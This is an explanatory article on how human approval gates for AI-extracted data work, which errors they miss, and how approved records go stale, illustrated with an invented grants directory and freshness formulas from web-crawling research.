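# Human review of AI-generated data: what an approval step catches and what it misses

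## How a human approval gate works in an AI data pipeline

In human review of AI-generated data, a person checks what an AI system has written, or proposes to write, into a dataset. Most of these datasets, such as directories of grants and courses, archives of legislation, and compilations of experimental results, collect information from other sources. People used to maintain them by visiting each source and copying whatever had changed. Large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) now do much of that copying. Because LLMs make mistakes, many operators have a person check their output before it is published. They usually do this with an approval gate, a step at which a person must accept, edit or reject an AI-proposed change before it takes effect.

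Software teams have worked this way for years. A programmer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, and a colleague reads the change line by line before it is merged. Some of the data pipelines described below use the same pull request process, with an LLM proposing the changes instead of a programmer.

### One record, from source page to publication

The example used throughout is an invented directory of 1,000 training programmes and funders, and its figures are also invented. Each programme or funder has one record, with fields such as the name, the application deadline, and the fee or award. Every 14 days, software fetches all 1,000 source pages, an LLM extracts the details and proposes changes, and one reviewer decides on each proposal.

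One of its records covers a small-grants fund and lists a deadline of 31 March and a maximum award of $20,000, both correct when the page was fetched on 1 January. On 8 January the fund's staff rewrite their page, moving the deadline to 30 April and adding a sentence saying the fund gave out $250,000 in total last year. The maximum award doesn't change.

The directory does not change for a week. On 15 January the software downloads the page again and stores a snapshot, a copy of the source as it was when fetched. Every later step uses this snapshot. The time between fetches of a source is called the scrape cycle, and here it is 14 days. If the fund's staff change the page again on 16 January, the system will not detect the change until 29 January.

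*AI-Powered Web Scraper*, a developer's account, describes software built for an events list at the Canadian non-profit AI Governance & Safety. The program finds events on each organisation's overview page, then visits each event's own page for details. Before passing a page to the LLM, it removes scripts and other irrelevant markup, which halves the length on average. If a page fails to load, the program retries, logs the problem and continues with the rest. A full run over roughly 20 sites and 200 pages cost about $0.25 with GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's most economical model at the time. At that rate, extraction for the invented directory would cost little more than a dollar per cycle, and the reviewer's hours would probably account for most of the running cost.

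Extraction turns the snapshot into a structured record. The LLM receives the cleaned text, instructions and a schema that lists the permitted fields and the type of value each may hold. In *LitCurate* (2026), a framework for building scientific databases out of papers, the model must return its answer as JSON, a standard machine-readable format, and the software validates that answer against the schema. Such a check would reject a deadline of "soon" but accept a wrong date in the right format. In the January run, the model gets the fund's deadline right but the award wrong, because it mistakes last year's total for the maximum grant.

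The software now compares the extracted record with the current one, field by field, and builds a diff, which shows only the fields that would change. For the small-grants fund, the diff has two rows.

| Field | Current record | Proposed record | Supporting text in the snapshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | 31 March | 30 April | "Applications close on 30 April" |
| Maximum award | $20,000 | $250,000 | "Last year we gave $250,000 in total" |

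If the model had returned the old deadline, both records would have shown the same deadline and the first row would not exist. This would be a missed change, meaning that the source changed but the system proposed no update, so the reviewer would see no diff for it.

The last column of the table describes an optional feature. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes its use at the drug companies Bayer and Roche, where software extracted data from old reports. The software returned each value with the verbatim source text, the page number and the name of the report section. As a result, curators spent less time searching and could see when the model had based its answer on a section that did not contain the information. This typically happened because an earlier processing step had dropped the title page or because the instructions were too vague.

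The reviewer then decides what to do with the proposal. In the invented directory, the right decision is to edit it by accepting the new deadline and restoring the award to $20,000. Accepting a wrong AI proposal is undercorrection, and rejecting or changing a correct one is overcorrection. The detection rate, the share of wrong proposals shown to a reviewer that the reviewer flags, measures only how well the reviewer avoids undercorrection, so someone who rejected every diff would score 100%.

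*RxnOptBench* (2026), a test of how well LLMs choose conditions for chemical reactions, documents the approval step in unusual detail. A chain of AI models and automatic checks first converts tables of experimental results from chemistry papers into structured records. The review screen then shows an image of the source table beside editable fields, with buttons to accept, save edits, skip or reject, and the software stores each verdict with a timestamp. Six paid interns, four at master's level and two at doctoral level, compared every extracted table with the source PDF. Only accepted tables become test questions, and 552 of the 911 candidates made it into the final set.

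That last rule is harmless in a dataset that people build once, but not in a live directory, where the old record is already public. If the reviewer skips the January diff, or rejects the whole diff because of the award, readers will keep seeing a deadline of 31 March.

After approval, the software writes the new values into the public listing. The approved record becomes the current one, and the system will compare the 29 January snapshot with it. The system runs 26 cycles a year and makes about 26,000 comparisons. Freshness, the share of records that still match their source at a given moment, measures how current the directory stays between cycles.

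### A working pipeline in physics

Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, describe a system that resembles the invented directory at nearly every step. Physicists who search for dark matter publish their results as curves on a graph, each marking the particle masses and interaction strengths that an experiment has ruled out. The public repository AxionLimits collects more than 600 of these curves, and one volunteer does most of the upkeep. Every day the system pulls in new papers, filters them by keyword, extracts any new curve, writes code to plot it, and opens a pull request.

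The diff is a picture that shows all existing limits in grey and the proposed one in red, so an expert can judge whether the new limit is plausible without reading code. Tags in the pull request's title, such as "low confidence" or "convention review", direct the expert's attention to doubtful cases. A weekly job checks papers already in the collection for new versions and withdrawals. Early on, one experiment's physicists withdrew their paper two days after the system had processed it, and the job submitted the removal of its curve for human approval, which all deletions require.

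The accuracy figures help explain why the pipeline would need an expert at the end. On 329 papers whose curves were already in the repository, the better of two extraction methods, running on the model Claude Fable 5, closely matched the existing curve in 52.6% of the comparisons that could be scored. The simpler method, which now runs on live papers, did so in 20.9%. Some mismatches are not really errors, since a paper may report both a conservative and an optimistic limit, and the volunteer may have picked the one the method did not. Even so, a reviewer should expect many proposals to need work. Yuan and Ramanathan have so far kept the proposals in their own copy of the repository and have deliberately merged none into the community's version.

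### Where else the person can stand

In all of these cases approval comes before publication. A commercial example is Fin Operator, from the customer-service software company Fin, formerly Intercom. Fin's main product is an AI agent that answers customers' questions. Operator is a second agent, for the staff who maintain the help articles and rules that the first depends on. If a user pastes in a policy change, for example, Operator searches the help centre for every affected article and drafts the edits. Intercom's launch announcement, *Meet Operator*, defines the resulting proposal as "a structured diff of what's changing and why".

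According to Fin, the diff shows additions in green and deletions in red, and the user can edit the green text before approving it. Edits to existing articles go live on approval, but approving a new article only saves a draft, which somebody must then open and publish. Fin also lists a known fault in which the preview of a pending article update shows only the title. Operator, which became generally available on 6 August 2026, usually acts on a request or a document from a member of staff, whereas the invented directory responds to changes on other people's websites. Operator cannot edit scraped pages.

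Small teams use simpler setups. At AI Governance & Safety, volunteers review scraped events in a shared spreadsheet, and a separate system adds the approved ones to the public list. aisafety.events' *AI Safety Events Tracker* follows the same pattern. Software finds and classifies events related to AI safety, a team curates them, and selected events enter a public database.

Some pipelines publish AI-generated data first and review it later. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of the research centre CSET, does this with AGORA, its archive of laws, regulations and other documents about AI. The archive covered over 1,000 laws and policies by June 2026, according to the observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). According to its *Documentation*, a human screener first decides whether a document belongs in the archive.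 An LLM then drafts summaries of the whole document and of each segment, which go into the public dataset immediately, flagged as unreviewed machine output. An annotator later revises the drafts, and then a second annotator, the validator, reviews the whole document again.

Users who want only reviewed text can filter on the flag, but it switches off when the annotator finishes, before the validator begins. A separate field records validation. The Observatory considers the machine-written summaries generally reliable and intends them more for skimming than for analysis, which makes early release easier to defend. Publishing a wrong grant deadline would be worse, even with a flag.

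A pipeline with monitoring but no approval step publishes records without waiting for a person to approve them. People may watch the output, test samples and fix the software when something looks wrong. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for solar-cell results. Software monitors journal feeds, an LLM extracts the details of each device, automatic checks discard physically impossible values, and the rest goes into a public database. By the time of the paper, the pipeline had added 7,816 devices from 2,582 publications.

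They leave people out partly for speed, since the earlier hand-curated database covered the literature only up to 2021. They also question how good human curation is. When 13 specialists annotated papers to make a reference set, all of them agreed in only 13% of cases. After those disagreements were arbitrated, the best models matched the reference set on more than 90% of the values they extracted. That test covered only 20 papers, and up to one extracted value in ten could still be wrong, with no reviewer to catch it. That error rate may well be tolerable for studying trends across thousands of devices.

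Pre-annotation, in which people correct labels suggested by an AI system, is instead usually used to produce a fixed set of examples for training or testing other systems. There is no current record to compare against, so the reviewer works from the draft and the source. *WCXB* (2026), a test of software that extracts the main content from web pages, used the model Claude to draft the correct answers. Scripts checked the drafts, Claude agents made four further passes to find and fix problems, and a human annotator reviewed all the changes and settled disagreements between the passes. *RxnOptBench* also used pre-annotation, with an approval gate as the last stage. The categories overlap, and the useful question about any dataset is whether a record can reach users before a person has accepted it.

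### What the gate is meant to guarantee

The people who run these systems describe the guarantee similarly. Fin promises that Operator "never publishes, deletes, or modifies content directly". Yuan and Ramanathan write that nothing merges without human approval. Brian Donohue, Fin's vice-president of product, made a stronger claim about the approval step in VentureBeat's *Intercom, now called Fin, launches an AI agent*: "we're taking zero risk on this".

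These sources disagree about how long human approval should last. Donohue told VentureBeat that he expects the arrangement to evolve, but that letting Operator make changes by itself is too big a leap for now. The process behind the AI safety events tracker might also become fully automatic one day, according to its page. Yuan and Ramanathan treat the human gate as the purpose of the design rather than a temporary measure.

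Taken literally, the guarantee is that no AI-proposed change takes effect until a person approves it. Software can enforce this completely by withholding the write until somebody clicks. Most readers of a dataset will take "human-reviewed" as a stronger guarantee that a competent person compared the proposal with its source and found it correct. Yuan and Ramanathan ask for this stronger review when they write that experts must still check the chosen result, its assumptions and its conventions against the paper, which takes more than a glance at a red curve. Such a review depends on the reviewer's judgement, so it is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence supports. In the invented directory, clicking "accept" on the $250,000 award would satisfy the literal guarantee, but the stronger one requires the reviewer to read the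 sentence the award came from.

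## Which errors an approval gate can and cannot catch

The case for trusting a dataset because a person approved it rests on four premises:

1. A reviewer saw every published value.
2. A reviewer who sees a wrong value has the means to recognise it.
3. The reviewer does recognise it.
4. A value that was right at approval is still right when somebody uses it.

The third premise depends on the reviewer's attention and judgement, and the fourth depends on what happens to the source after approval. Later sections test both. The first two depend on what the pipeline shows the reviewer, so they can fail even if the reviewer is careful and has plenty of time.

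### Values that never reach the reviewer

In the invented directory, the reviewer sees only the values that would change, and the rest stay public without anyone reviewing them again. Somebody did see the small-grants fund's deadline of 31 March when it was first added, so the first premise holds in a narrow sense. But a reader in February needs to know that the deadline still matched the fund's page at the last scrape, and only the software has checked that for unchanged values.

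When this check fails, it misses a change. The download may fail and leave the software with the previous snapshot, or the LLM may overlook the new date. The LLM may also leave the field blank, in which case the outcome depends on how the developer wrote the comparison. If the software treats a blank as a deletion, the reviewer sees a proposal to erase the deadline and can investigate. If it treats a blank as "no change", the old deadline stays and the reviewer sees nothing. The second setting is tempting because it spares the reviewer many spurious deletion proposals.

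Omissions are common enough to matter. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared an LLM with a human at extracting data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The model did best on dates, with 97.3% accuracy, and on numbers, with 92.7%. Most of its errors in those fields were omissions or values in the wrong format. Accuracy may differ on funders' web pages, but the same rate for dates would mean 27 errors per cycle across 1,000 deadlines, and many of them could be blanks.

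Older extraction software fails differently. It relies on wrappers, sets of rules tied to a page's layout, such as "take the second cell of the table headed Dates". According to *Co-Scraper* (2026), even renaming an element in the page's code can break these rules. A broken wrapper may return nothing, which is fairly easy to notice. *Design of Automatically Adaptable Web Wrappers* (2011) pointed out that it may also keep running and return corrupted data. For a live directory, the worst case is a wrapper that keeps returning the old value, perhaps because it now reads a "previous round" box with last year's date. The output then matches the current record every cycle, so the reviewer never sees a diff.

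In *Wrapper Maintenance*, Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2011) measured how often wrappers stop working as expected. They monitored 27 wrappers on 23 websites from May 1999 to March 2000, running the same queries every 7 to 10 days and comparing the results with the last correct output. A manual check of 438 comparisons found 37 changes, seven of which came from edits to the wrappers themselves. Their program learned what each field normally looked like (a street address, for example, starts with a number and a capitalised word) and raised an alarm when new data looked statistically different. It caught 35 of the 37 changes and raised 13 false alarms. Because the method depends on the data changing in appearance, it would miss a wrapper that keeps returning an old deadline, which still looks like a deadline.

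*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes a test built on small programs that fetch live answers from websites. About 5% of the programs needed repair during the evaluation because a site had changed. A crash, an empty result or an obviously invalid answer triggered a repair, but a plausible wrong answer would not have, so the true share of broken programs may be higher.

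Reading pages with an LLM avoids much of this. *Web Price Extraction* (2026) says the main advantage of AI methods is that they are robust to layout changes, because they do not depend on hard-coded rules. If the small-grants fund's web designer renames every element on the page, an LLM can still find "Applications close on 30 April". But the LLM can only read what the rest of the pipeline gives it. In *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data* (2025), a study of digitised historical tables, most of the missing cells came from unusual layouts that the non-LLM parts of the pipeline could not handle.

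Some developers also use LLMs to write scrapers instead of using them to read every page, an approach that *Web Price Extraction* recommends. These scrapers again rely on fixed rules. *Social-Annotate* (2026), a browser extension for collecting social media data, also uses such rules. According to its documentation, when a rule goes stale, tools "silently fail" and leave gaps that are difficult to detect afterwards. The extension's repair agent therefore drafts new rules and shows the operator a diff of them, so a person can review the extractor as well as the data.

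Even failures that people notice may go unfixed for a long time. *Large Language Models as Control Planes for Industrial-Scale Web Data Extraction* (Marineli, 2025) describes the news pipeline at Meltwater, a media-monitoring company that processes billions of posts a day. The pipeline's wrappers need constant retuning, and the people responsible "cannot keep up with the cases that need intervention". The paper is a doctoral proposal and gives no figures on the backlog, but Meltwater supports the research and has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

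Automatic checks placed ahead of the reviewer can also cause missed changes. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (Achkar, Gollub and colleagues, 2026) collected 301,871 systematic reviews, which are studies that gather and assess the existing research on a question. For the 72,678 reviews with full text, an LLM extracted details of the review's method, such as its criteria for including studies, and copied out a passage to support each detail. Software then checked whether the passage appeared in the document, and a second model judged whether it supported the detail. The pipeline erased any detail that failed either test, tried once more to fill it in, and applied the same tests to the result.

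The team then checked 60 reviews by hand, 20 each from the mostly filled, partly filled and mostly empty records. In the partly filled group, the LLM had often found the right information, but the verification stage had deleted it. This mainly affected information that was spread over several sentences or needed slight interpretation. Most of the mostly empty records came from corrections, supplements or registration forms that did not contain the information. A user cannot tell from a blank field whether the information was deleted or was never in the document. Achkar and colleagues chose strict tests because they preferred gaps to errors, and they give no overall rate of wrongful deletion.

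The same design could easily remove correct data from the invented directory. If a funder writes that its next round opens on 1 April and runs for four weeks, a good model would propose 29 April as the closing date. A strict text-matching check would delete that date because it doesn't appear on the page, so the reviewer would never see the correct date.

A reviewer also cannot see records that the system never discovers. These omissions don't make any published value wrong, but people use a directory to find out what exists, so a missing programme misleads them too. The perovskite solar-cell database shows how much can depend on the discovery step. Over 106 days, the software of Shabih and colleagues parsed 91,387 papers and identified 311 as relevant. It could extract data from only the 75 that were open access. If the final filter had relied on the short summaries in journal feeds, it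 would have found 13 of those 75. The software found the other 62 because it fetched the abstracts first. A reviewer could have checked the data from the first 13 papers perfectly and had no sign that the others existed.

An empty review queue can therefore mean either that nothing changed on 1,000 pages or that the software failed to read them. A reviewer would probably suspect a total failure but might miss a partial one. Suppose the directory normally produces 40 diffs per cycle, and a web host starts blocking the scraper from a quarter of the pages. The expected number of diffs drops to 30. If changes on different pages are independent, a healthy pipeline would also produce 30 or fewer diffs in about 6% of cycles, or once or twice a year, so the reviewer would have no good reason to worry, at least in the first cycle. A count of successfully read pages beside the queue would reveal the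 problem immediately.

### Fields that software clears in advance

A reviewer may also skip a value because software has marked it as safe. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system in Portugal. Householders had submitted around 80,000 applications to be reimbursed for energy-efficient home improvements, with an average of eleven documents each. GPT-4o extracted details such as invoice values from the documents, and software compared them with what the applicant had entered on the form. The reviewer saw "No Verification Needed" if the two matched and a request for a manual check if they differed.

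To test the system, the team classified about 7,000 fields from 200 applications.

| Result | Share of fields |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 88% |
| Minor error that a reviewer can recognise at once, such as a misspelling | 5% |
| Real problem that the system failed to flag | 0% |
| False alarm | 3% |
| File that the model could not read properly | 4% |

The third row matters most for an approval gate, because it covers errors in fields labelled as not needing review. (Marques and colleagues call these false positives, though many readers would expect "false negatives".) The 0% figure is reassuring, but it is rounded. The true share could be anything below 0.5%, or up to about 34 of the 7,000 fields. At that upper limit, reviewers would miss nearly 14,000 problems across 80,000 applications, though the true number could also be close to zero.

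The rate is low because the system compares two separate accounts of the same purchase, the applicant's form and the supplier's invoice. A misreading of the invoice would rarely produce the exact figure on the form, so most misreadings lead to a manual check. But the invented directory compares each new extraction with its own previous record, so a stuck extractor or a failed download produces a match every time. The Portuguese result is therefore weak evidence about missed changes in a live directory.

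The Portuguese system also handled unreadable documents sensibly. Roughly 10% of the documents were in unsupported formats, and the software flagged each one for manual review, so reviewers knew which ones it had not read.

Marques and colleagues also report that the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the system was introduced, which they take as a sign that reviewers were making fewer mistakes. That may be right, but appeals would miss most of the problems that the system fails to flag, because these would usually be mistakes in the applicant's favour, which applicants have no reason to appeal.

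### Wrong values the reviewer cannot recognise

Even when a wrong value appears in a diff, the reviewer needs some way to tell that it is wrong. Some errors are much easier to recognize than others.

| What the reviewer sees | Example | What would reveal the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An implausible proposal | A small fund's maximum award rises from $20,000 to $250,000 | The diff alone |
| A plausible proposal that the source contradicts | The fee belongs to a different course on the same page | The full source page |
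| A proposal that agrees with its source but is wrong | The provider forgot to update its own page | Another source, or background knowledge |
| Nothing | A missed change | A check outside the review queue |

Missed changes don't count towards the detection rate either, so a reviewer can score 100% however many errors fall in the last row.

The second row includes a well-documented error, a number copied correctly but from the wrong row. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cite the wrong cell of a table or leave out relevant rows. On one set of questions, between 5.7% and 46.5% of responses contained at least one such mistake, depending on the model. Telling one of the models not to omit or miscite anything only reduced its rate from 14.0% to 12.5%. These were fairly small models, and the count includes reasoning mistakes that did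 not affect the final answer, so a current frontier model filling in a directory would probably do much better.

Yang and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to find the mistakes. The model sometimes marked wrong responses as correct, so they gave it the right answer to each question. The directory's reviewer has no answer key, only the diff and perhaps a quotation. A quotation can be accurate without supporting the value. For example, "Fee: $1,800" may appear word for word on the page but belong to the course listed below.

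*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) shows how misleading citations can be. The researchers planted errors in a table of data that people had extracted from ten documents, then asked an LLM to check it. Swapped rows and columns had left 40 cells with entries that belonged elsewhere in the table. The LLM flagged none of them, and it cited the pages the entries came from as evidence that they were correct. Newer models may do better, but a human reviewer who checks only that an entry appears on the cited page would make the same mistake.

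Having the full source does not always settle whether an entry is correct. The 13 specialists who annotated papers for the perovskite database had the full papers, but they often disagreed because a single paragraph contained measurements from several solar cells and it was unclear which measurement belonged to which cell.

Matching a page to the wrong organisation is even harder to notice. Suppose two charities in different countries are both called the Northfield Foundation, and the software attaches one's $50,000 award to the other's record. The reviewer opens the source and finds a genuine page from the Northfield Foundation offering $50,000. Only a detail such as the address or registration number would reveal the error. The risk depends on the kind of name. In *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data*, failures to match county names accounted for only two missing cells,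 but counties, unlike charities, come from a fixed list.

A source may also be wrong. A proposal that repeats the source's error will match it, so the reviewer needs information from somewhere else to catch the error. Marques and colleagues describe a second Portuguese programme, for companies expanding abroad, in which reviewers check key information against government databases. The LLM had no access to those databases, so the team told the reviewers about this limit and mostly gave the model other tasks. A directory's reviewer often has no equivalent database.

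### Five errors in the example directory

The invented directory lists a bookkeeping course at $1,450. The fee has not changed, but the model swaps two digits and returns $1,540, which looks to the reviewer like an ordinary price increase. The reviewer can see the mismatch if the diff includes the supporting text, but otherwise has to open the page. Software could catch most errors of this kind by searching the snapshot for the proposed figure, since $1,540 probably appears nowhere on it.

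That search would not catch a value from the wrong year. Suppose a fellowship's page lists last year's closing date, 15 May, above this year's, 1 June, and the model picks 15 May. The reviewer sees a plausible date with an accurate quotation from the page beside it. Requiring the quoted passage to include the year of the round would expose the mistake, and so would reading the rest of the page.

Suppose a training provider raises its fee from $900 to $1,200 on its application form but forgets to update the page that the directory scrapes. The page hasn't changed, so no diff appears. If the programme were new to the directory, the reviewer would see a proposed fee of $900 that matched the page and would have no reason to reject it. The record would also count as fresh, because it matches its source. To catch this error, the reviewer needs a second source, such as the application form or the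 provider's reply to an email.

Another programme closes, and its organiser deletes the page. The software logs the download error and moves on, so there is no snapshot to extract from and no diff to review. The directory still advertises the programme. A simple remedy is to queue the record for review after two failed downloads in a row. This would not cover websites that send their home page in place of a missing page, because the download appears to succeed. For those, the software would need to check that the programme's name still appears in the snapshot.

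The last error is a new programme that the system never finds. The reviewer has no record of it to review, and checking the existing 1,000 records won't reveal it. The operator could estimate how many programmes are missing by comparing the directory with a list that somebody else compiled. If a national association lists 200 programmes and the directory has 160 of them, the directory covers roughly 80% of what exists, so the total would be about 1,250, with about 250 missing. This calculation assumes that a programme on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Both lists will probably favour well-known programmes, so the true coverage is likely to be lower than 80%.

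## How approved data goes stale

A reviewer who approves a diff confirms that a value matches a snapshot, but somebody who uses the directory needs the value that is current on the day they apply. The fourth premise, that a value right at approval is still right when somebody uses it, depends on how much time passes and what happens to the source in between. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake can leave the small-grants fund's record out of date, in four ways.

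The fund's staff may change the page after the fetch, and the software won't notice until the next one.

The diff may also wait in a queue. The software has had the new deadline of 30 April since 15 January, but readers see the old one, 31 March, until the reviewer approves the change.

A worse problem arises if the reviewer approves an old diff after a newer one. Suppose the diff of 15 January is still pending on 29 January, when the software finds that the deadline has moved to 15 May. The queue now holds two diffs for one field. A reviewer who starts with the newest will approve 15 May and then replace it with 30 April. Both diffs match their snapshots, so reading the supporting text wouldn't reveal the mistake. The next fetch will produce a diff that corrects it if the software compares each snapshot with the public record. But if the software skips pages that haven't changed since the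 last fetch to save money, the wrong deadline could stay up until the fund next edits its page.

Lastly, the source's owner may not have updated it. The training provider, for example, put its higher fee only on its application form. In *Medicaid managed care organizations' experiences with network adequacy*, a US health insurer describes the same problem, saying that when doctors move without telling the insurer, "we can't update it".

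### Freshness and age

Around 2000, Cho and Garcia-Molina were maintaining a copy of 42 million web pages at Stanford and wanted to know how often to fetch each one. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, they worked out how stale a copy becomes between fetches.

Their model treats changes as random. Each record changes at an average rate of λ times per day, and the chance of a change tomorrow doesn't depend on when the last one happened. (Statisticians call this a Poisson process.) The probability that a copy is still correct t days after the snapshot is then e^(−λt). If the software fetches the record every I days and publishes at once, t runs from 0 to I, and averaging over that period gives

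average freshness = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

Their paper has no reviewer in it, but a constant review delay of D days is easy to add. The version that readers see is then between D and D + I days old, which multiplies the average by e^(−λD):

average freshness = e^(−λD) × (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

Freshness treats a record that went out of date this morning the same as one that went out of date last year. Cho and Garcia-Molina therefore define a second measure, age. A record's age is zero while it matches its source, and otherwise it is the time since the source first changed. Writing F for average freshness,

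average age = D + I/2 − (1 − F)/λ

The first two terms are the average time since the snapshot, and the last subtracts the part of that time when the copy was still correct. With no delay, this is the same as Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula, I × (1/2 − 1/r + (1 − e^(−r))/r²), where r = λI.

A record for a funder with several grant rounds a year could easily change once every 90 days on average. Most records in the invented directory change less often, since its usual 40 diffs per cycle work out to about one change per record per year.

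| Fetched every | Review delay | Average freshness | Average age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | None | 92.6% | 0.35 days |
| 14 days | 7 days | 85.7% | 1.1 days |
| 1 day | 7 days | 92.0% | 0.3 days |
| 90 days | None | 63.2% | 11.9 days |

The ages look small because they include all the records that are still correct, which count as zero. The stale records have been stale for an average of nearly 5 days in the first row and about 32 days in the last.

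The first two rows show that the approval gate can make the data worse. Among 100 such records, about 7 are stale at a typical moment if changes go live immediately, and about 14 if they wait a week for approval. If an outdated value does as much harm as a wrong one, the reviewer would have to keep about 7 wrong values per 100 records out of the directory to make up for the delay. A very accurate model may not produce that many wrong values.

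Fetching more often doesn't help much if the review queue is slow. A directory that scrapes daily and takes a week to review is slightly less fresh than one that scrapes every fortnight and reviews on the same day. To keep average freshness at 80%, the example record needs a fetch every 41 days if approval is immediate, and every 27 days if it takes a week. Operators may still be tempted to speed up the scraping first, because it is so cheap.

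All of these figures assume that the software notices every change, so missed changes would lower them further.

### Scheduled deadlines and bursts of change

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption that pages change at random by fetching around 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every 10 days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted pattern. They accept that pages with regular updates may not fit, but argue that nobody can pick these out from hundreds of millions of pages. The operator of a directory with only 1,000 records can identify which ones are updated regularly.

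For example, a grant fund that closes its round on 31 March is unlikely to edit the date in February and very likely to edit it in April, so a fetch in mid-April is worth much more than the model predicts. A deadline can also become useless without any change to the page. On 1 April, a record that lists "31 March" may still match the source and so count as fresh, but nobody can apply.

When edits come in bursts, the model can underestimate or overestimate freshness. If a funder edits its page five times in one afternoon, the model counts five changes, although a single fetch that evening would catch them all. It therefore underestimates that record's freshness. When many pages change at once, the review delay grows and the model overestimates freshness across the queue. Suppose the reviewer can decide 60 diffs per cycle, and 160 arrive in the first cycle of January instead of the usual 40.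 That leaves a backlog of 100, which shrinks by only 20 in each later cycle and takes ten weeks to clear. Many people probably look for funding in those weeks, when a long-run average of freshness would be least informative.

### Which pages to fetch more often

An operator with a limited number of fetches has to decide how to divide them among pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina report a proof that fetching every page equally often always does better than the intuitive rule of fetching pages in proportion to how often they change, unless all the pages change at the same rate, in which case the two rules are identical.

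They explain why with an example of two web pages. One changes nine times a day, once in each ninth of the day, and the other changes once a day. The operator can fetch only one page a day.

1. If the operator fetches the slow page at midday, there is a 1/2 chance that it has already changed. If it has, the new copy stays correct for the remaining half of the day. The expected gain is 1/2 × 1/2, or a quarter of a day.
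2. If the operator fetches the fast page in the middle of one of its nine intervals, there is again a 1/2 chance that it has changed in that interval. But the new copy stays correct for only 1/18 of a day, so the expected gain is 1/36 of a day.

The fetch is therefore worth nine times as much on the slow page.

The schedule for refetching pages can greatly affect how fresh a collection stays. Using change rates from their 1999 data, Cho and Garcia-Molina predicted the freshness of a collection of 100 million pages, with an average of one fetch per page per month. Fetching every page equally often gave 57% freshness, and the best possible schedule gave 62%. Fetching pages in proportion to how often they changed gave only 12%. Under that rule, every page changes the same number of times between fetches on average, roughly eight in this case because 23% of the pages changed at least daily. Pages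 that hardly ever changed therefore became as stale as those that changed most often, although a monthly fetch would have kept them almost perfectly fresh.

The schedule that maximises average freshness may never fetch the pages that change fastest. For five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five fetches a day shared among them, the optimal rates are 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 fetches a day. The rates that minimise average age rise gently from 0.84 to 1.09, because an outdated copy's age keeps growing until the page is fetched again, while its freshness doesn't fall any further.

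The reasoning about fetches also applies fairly well to the reviewer's hours, which are scarcer in the invented directory. If the directory listed the number of places left on each course, the reviewer would spend much of the week approving figures that were wrong by the next morning. It would be better to leave that field out and link to the provider's page.

The analysis also assumes that every page matters equally. Cho and Garcia-Molina's preliminary work suggests that a page twice as important should be fetched more often, though not necessarily twice as often. In a directory, the fields that change often (deadlines, and whether applications are open) tend to be the ones people act on, which is a reason to check them more often than freshness alone would justify.

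### AISafety.com's maintenance schedule

AISafety.com, which lists courses, funders, events and other resources for people interested in AI safety, has published a schedule for checking its lists. Its staff used to make most changes as they heard about them. In January 2025 they added regular checks of every list, which *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes* (Robertson, 2025) describes as a minimum.

| Resource | Planned checks |
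| --- | --- |
| Events and training | New entries twice a week; missing dates and changed deadlines every 2 weeks |
| Funders | Whether applications are open every 2 weeks; everything else every 3 months |
| Courses and communities | Every 3 months |
| Projects | Every 3 months, plus a request to the owners of active projects every 6 months |
| Donation guide | Links every 3 months; the whole guide every 6 months |

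The job listings need no such check, because they are a filtered copy of another organisation's database and update automatically.

The most useful feature is that the interval between checks depends on the field as well as the record. If a funder opens or closes applications once every 90 days on average, checking fortnightly keeps that field about 93% fresh, while checking quarterly would keep it only 63% fresh. A course description that changes once a year stays about 88% fresh with quarterly checks, so checking more often would help little. Project owners can also respond to the request by reporting changes that scraping cannot find because they never reached the project's own page.

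Robertson's post is a plan and gives no figures on how many errors the checks find or whether the checks happen on time. The experience of US health insurers suggests that doing the checks on time matters a great deal.

### A 90-day rule that leaves many errors in place

Most Americans with private health insurance pay less if they see a doctor in their insurer's network, and they find one through the insurer's provider directory. These directories are probably the best-studied example of listings that go stale. People, rather than LLMs, have mostly maintained them, but the problem of keeping a copy up to date with thousands of independent sources is the same.

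For plan years from January 2022, a section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2020) requires insurers and employers' health plans to verify every directory listing at least once every 90 days. They must also have a procedure for removing listings they cannot verify, and must update the online directory within two business days of receiving new information from a provider.

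Audits still find many errors in health plans' provider directories. According to Mayer Brown's *DOL Issues Enforcement Alert Advising Plan Sponsors* (2026), the US Department of Labor called more than 27,000 providers listed by 37 health plans and found that 36% of the directory information was incorrect. *Assessing access to cardiologists and endocrinologists in the Texas ACA market* (Haeder, Lou and Xu, 2026) found directory errors in 27.3% of calls to cardiologists and 25.2% of calls to endocrinologists in autumn 2023. The true rates may be higher, because around four in ten calls never reached anyone who could confirm the details.

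It is almost certainly a coincidence that the 36% is very close to what the freshness formula gives for a 90-day cycle and one change every 90 days, since doctors don't move or change specialty four times a year. If a listing changed once every two years, a working 90-day check would leave about 6% of listings stale. Error rates several times higher suggest that many checks either don't happen or don't work, and that a shorter legal interval would not help much on its own.

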